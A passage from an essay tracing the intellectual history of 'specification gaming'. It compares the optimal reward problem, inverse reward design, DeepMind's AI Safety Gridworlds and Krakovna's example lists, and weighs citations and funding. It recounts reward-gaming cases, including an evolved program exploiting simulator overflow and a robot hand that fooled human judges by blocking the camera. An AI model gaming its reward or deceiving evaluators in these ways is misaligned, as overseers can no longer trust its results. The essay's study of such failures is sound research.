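The optimal reward problem also separates the agent's reward from the designer's score, but the designer uses the score to choose the reward. Leike and colleagues cite neither Singh nor Sorg in their discussion, and they rule out the kind of solution that Singh and Sorg proposed. They write that an agent trained by peeking at the performance function would not count as progress, because they want methods that generalise, and that designers have no access to this function in real applications. For the sailing task, a search that uses the score could find a reward for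 clockwise movement. This would correct the agent's behaviour in the game, but it would not help a designer who couldn't write down the score.

The notation gives a small hint in the same direction. Sorg uses R* for the best reward to give the agent, while Leike and colleagues use it for the true objective, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write as r*. This is weak evidence of borrowing, because a star is a common way to mark a true value.

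Leike and colleagues cite inverse reward design in two places. When discussing side effects, they say it has shown promising results on toy problems. When discussing reward gaming, their term for reward hacking, they present it as a way for an agent to work out what its designer meant. They write that, ideally, agents would "charitably infer our intentions" instead of looking for loopholes.

The DeepMind researchers describe both papers slightly inaccurately. They credit Amodei and colleagues with the idea of treating a written reward as evidence about the true one. The 2016 paper proposed that agents be uncertain about their rewards, but treating the written reward as evidence was the main new idea of the 2017 paper. The researchers also write that inverse reward design has the agent ask a person when the intention is unclear. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mentioned this possibility but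 left it for future work, and in their experiments the robot only planned cautiously. These errors suggest that the DeepMind researchers already saw the two papers as parts of one project.

Inverse reward design would probably not solve the sailing task. It assumes that a reward leads to good behaviour in the environment it was written for, and here the loophole is in that environment. An agent that worked out what its reward encouraged on this track would find that moving back and forth was as good as sailing round it, and would have no reason to think the designer disagreed. The tomato task raises a similar problem. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could know that the bucket isn't an ingenious way to water all the tomatoes at once, like turning on a sprinkler. Inverse reward design helps only if the designer wrote the reward for a garden without a bucket, because the agent could then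 recognise that it was in a new situation.

Leike and colleagues also give a reason to treat specification problems as more urgent than robustness problems. An agent that copes badly with unfamiliar conditions loses reward, so it has an incentive to improve, but an agent has no incentive to correct a faulty reward.

### The lists and the name

Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote about "specification problems" and "reward gaming." In a blog post of 2 April 2018, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna used the term "specification gaming" for solutions that literally satisfy an objective but don't solve the problem the designer had in mind. This is the earliest use in the documents discussed here, though someone else may have used the phrase before. Krakovna neither claims to have coined it nor credits anyone else. She co-authored the 2017 paper and may have combined its two terms.

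Her definition, like "Concrete Problems," contrasts literal success with the designer's intent. A later version of the post, in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, links the words "hacking the reward function" to that paper. The post mentions neither the optimal reward problem nor inverse reward design.

In *Specification gaming examples in AI*, Krakovna combined several existing lists of unintended behaviour in AI systems into one and asked readers to send in more examples. She thanked Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan, among others, for collecting and contributing examples. In a later comment she gave much of the credit to Branwen, an independent writer whose website already had a list. She also thanked Joel Lehman in the later version of the post.

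A month earlier, Lehman and many other researchers had released *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand stories about programs and simulated creatures that evolve on a computer. Some of these programs and creatures had exposed unknown bugs or subverted the researchers' intentions. Lehman and his co-authors believed nobody had published such a collection before, because people in the field mostly told these stories to each other.

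An entry in Krakovna's list shows that an example could spread without a theory of reward design. In 1998, Robert Feldt described an evolved program for landing aircraft that got a perfect score by exploiting overflow errors in the simulator. It created forces so large that the simulator estimated them as zero. The list cites Feldt's study as the original source and credits Lehman and his co-authors for the example.

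The story also shows that "fitness" plays different roles in the two literatures. For Singh and colleagues, fitness is the true objective, and the agent's reward is a means to it. In digital evolution, a researcher writes the fitness function, and an evolved program can exploit its flaws. Feldt's program had perfect fitness by that function but had not learned to land a plane. The optimal reward problem doesn't describe such failures, because it treats the fitness function as correct by definition. Krakovna's post gives "evolutionary algorithms gaming the fitness function" as one of its main examples, which would be an odd choice if the idea had come from Singh and colleagues.

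A reader of the post objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what its user wants and decides to go against it. The objection is fair for Feldt's program and the boat, which had no information about anyone's intentions beyond the score. Krakovna used the term only for clear hacks, not for solutions that are merely poor, and acknowledged that the category was somewhat vague.

### DeepMind's essay of 2020

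Two years later, when the list had about 60 examples, Krakovna and colleagues discussed the idea more fully in DeepMind's essay. In the opening paragraphs, they credit existing lists and link to those by Lehman and Branwen.

DeepMind's blog post "Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" acknowledges that whether a loophole is a problem depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who uses Atari games to compare learning algorithms may be pleased when an agent finds one, because it shows that the algorithm is good at increasing the score. But a loophole is a problem for someone who wants a robot to stack blocks, if the robot flips a block over instead. The post places surprising solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at one end and, at the other, a pivotal move by the Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts. It says there is no objective way to separate undesirable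 solutions like the first from desirable ones like the second.

The essay also uses the term for more than faulty reward functions. In one example, a simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking, because its designers had made wrong assumptions about the simulator's physics. In another, people judged whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the agent learned to fool them by placing the hand between the object and the camera. Krakovna and colleagues count choosing the training environment and any extra rewards as part of specifying the task.

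They describe reward design, along with the design of the learning algorithm, as necessary for building an agent that does what its designers intend. Unlike Sorg, they consider a reward good if it captures the intended outcome, so the reward that suited Sorg's short-lived fishing agent would be a bad one. They do discuss reward shaping and repeat the lesson of the shaping theorem.

The essay's text never mentions Singh, Sorg or inverse reward design. Yet the essay asks whether designers could build agents that correct for mistaken assumptions instead of gaming them, which is close to the problem that inverse reward design addresses. Four of the essay's nine authors (Krakovna, Tom Everitt, Jan Leike and Legg) had co-written "AI Safety Gridworlds", which cites inverse reward design for this purpose, so they clearly knew about the method. They may have left it out because the essay is a short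 overview that mentions most solutions only by type.

Later researchers brought the two lines of work closer together. In its discussion of negative side effects, one of the five problems from 2016, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) presents inverse reward design as a sign that practical progress is possible. The formal study of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues cites both DeepMind's essay and the 1999 paper on the shaping theorem.

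### What the citations can establish

The record of citations is as follows:

| Document | Work by Singh or Sorg on rewards | Inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, June 2016 | Not cited | Not yet published |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017 | Cited for the reward design problem and the search for good rewards | Introduced here |
| Leike and colleagues, November 2017 | Not cited in the discussion | Cited for side effects and reward gaming |
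| Krakovna, April 2018 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Krakovna and colleagues, April 2020 | Not named in the text | Not named in the text |

The evidence fits separate origins followed by a merger that began with inverse reward design. A chain of citations runs from Singh through Hadfield-Menell to Leike, Krakovna and their co-authors. But the DeepMind researchers cited inverse reward design as a possible solution to a problem they already knew about from "Concrete Problems" and the boat race. Most of the examples of specification gaming came from people who collected stories.

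Nearly all these works distinguish a true objective from a proxy, but that doesn't show that one group took the distinction from another. Anyone who compares what a designer asked for with what the designer wanted will end up with a term for each. Goodhart's law makes a similar distinction, and so does the myth of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too. The 2017 paper and the 2020 essay both retell the myth, but neither needed the other as a source for it.

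Better evidence would be an idea that two groups were unlikely to reach independently. The four-part definition of the reward design problem is a good example, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say where they got it. Another would be the claim that a limited agent may need a reward that contradicts the true objective, but this claim appears in none of the safety documents from 2016 to 2020. The closest is the essay's remark that shaping can make some objectives easier to learn, which people knew long before 2009.

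A citation alone doesn't prove influence, because researchers often cite earlier work to show where their own fits in. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could have written their definition before finding the earlier paper, but this seems unlikely because they build on the earlier definition and explain what they changed. A missing citation proves even less. The 2020 essay doesn't cite inverse reward design, but its writers may still have known about it.

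### Affiliations and funding

The two academic accounts came mainly from universities. Singh, Lewis and Sorg were at Michigan, Barto was at Massachusetts, and the 2017 paper's five authors were all at Berkeley, though Pieter Abbeel also worked at OpenAI. Companies had a larger part in the safety documents. "Concrete Problems" came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and DeepMind produced both the gridworlds and the essay.

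Their funding also differed. The 2009 paper by Singh, Lewis and Barto lists grants from the US Air Force and Navy. The 2017 paper lists the Air Force too, along with the National Science Foundation, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Open Philanthropy is a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited resources. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, also supported Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems."

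These statements suggest that the optimal reward problem began as ordinary academic research with government support, and that by 2017 funders interested in AI safety were helping to pay for university research that built on it. But they don't show that those funders shaped the idea. The National Science Foundation grant was a graduate fellowship, which supports a student and not a particular paper. Russell, one of the authors, was closely involved with a funder, since he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at Berkeley. An acknowledgement also doesn't show how much money the researchers received, or what they would have done without it.

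Acknowledgements of specific contributions are better evidence. Leike and colleagues say they developed the tomato task from a suggestion by Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement. They developed the absent supervisor task with Max Harms and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. So people in these communities contributed directly to the early examples of specification problems, whoever paid for the research.

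The evidence that one academic account drew on the other is the definition that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues took from Singh and colleagues. The Air Force funded both accounts, but we can infer little from that about how they are related.
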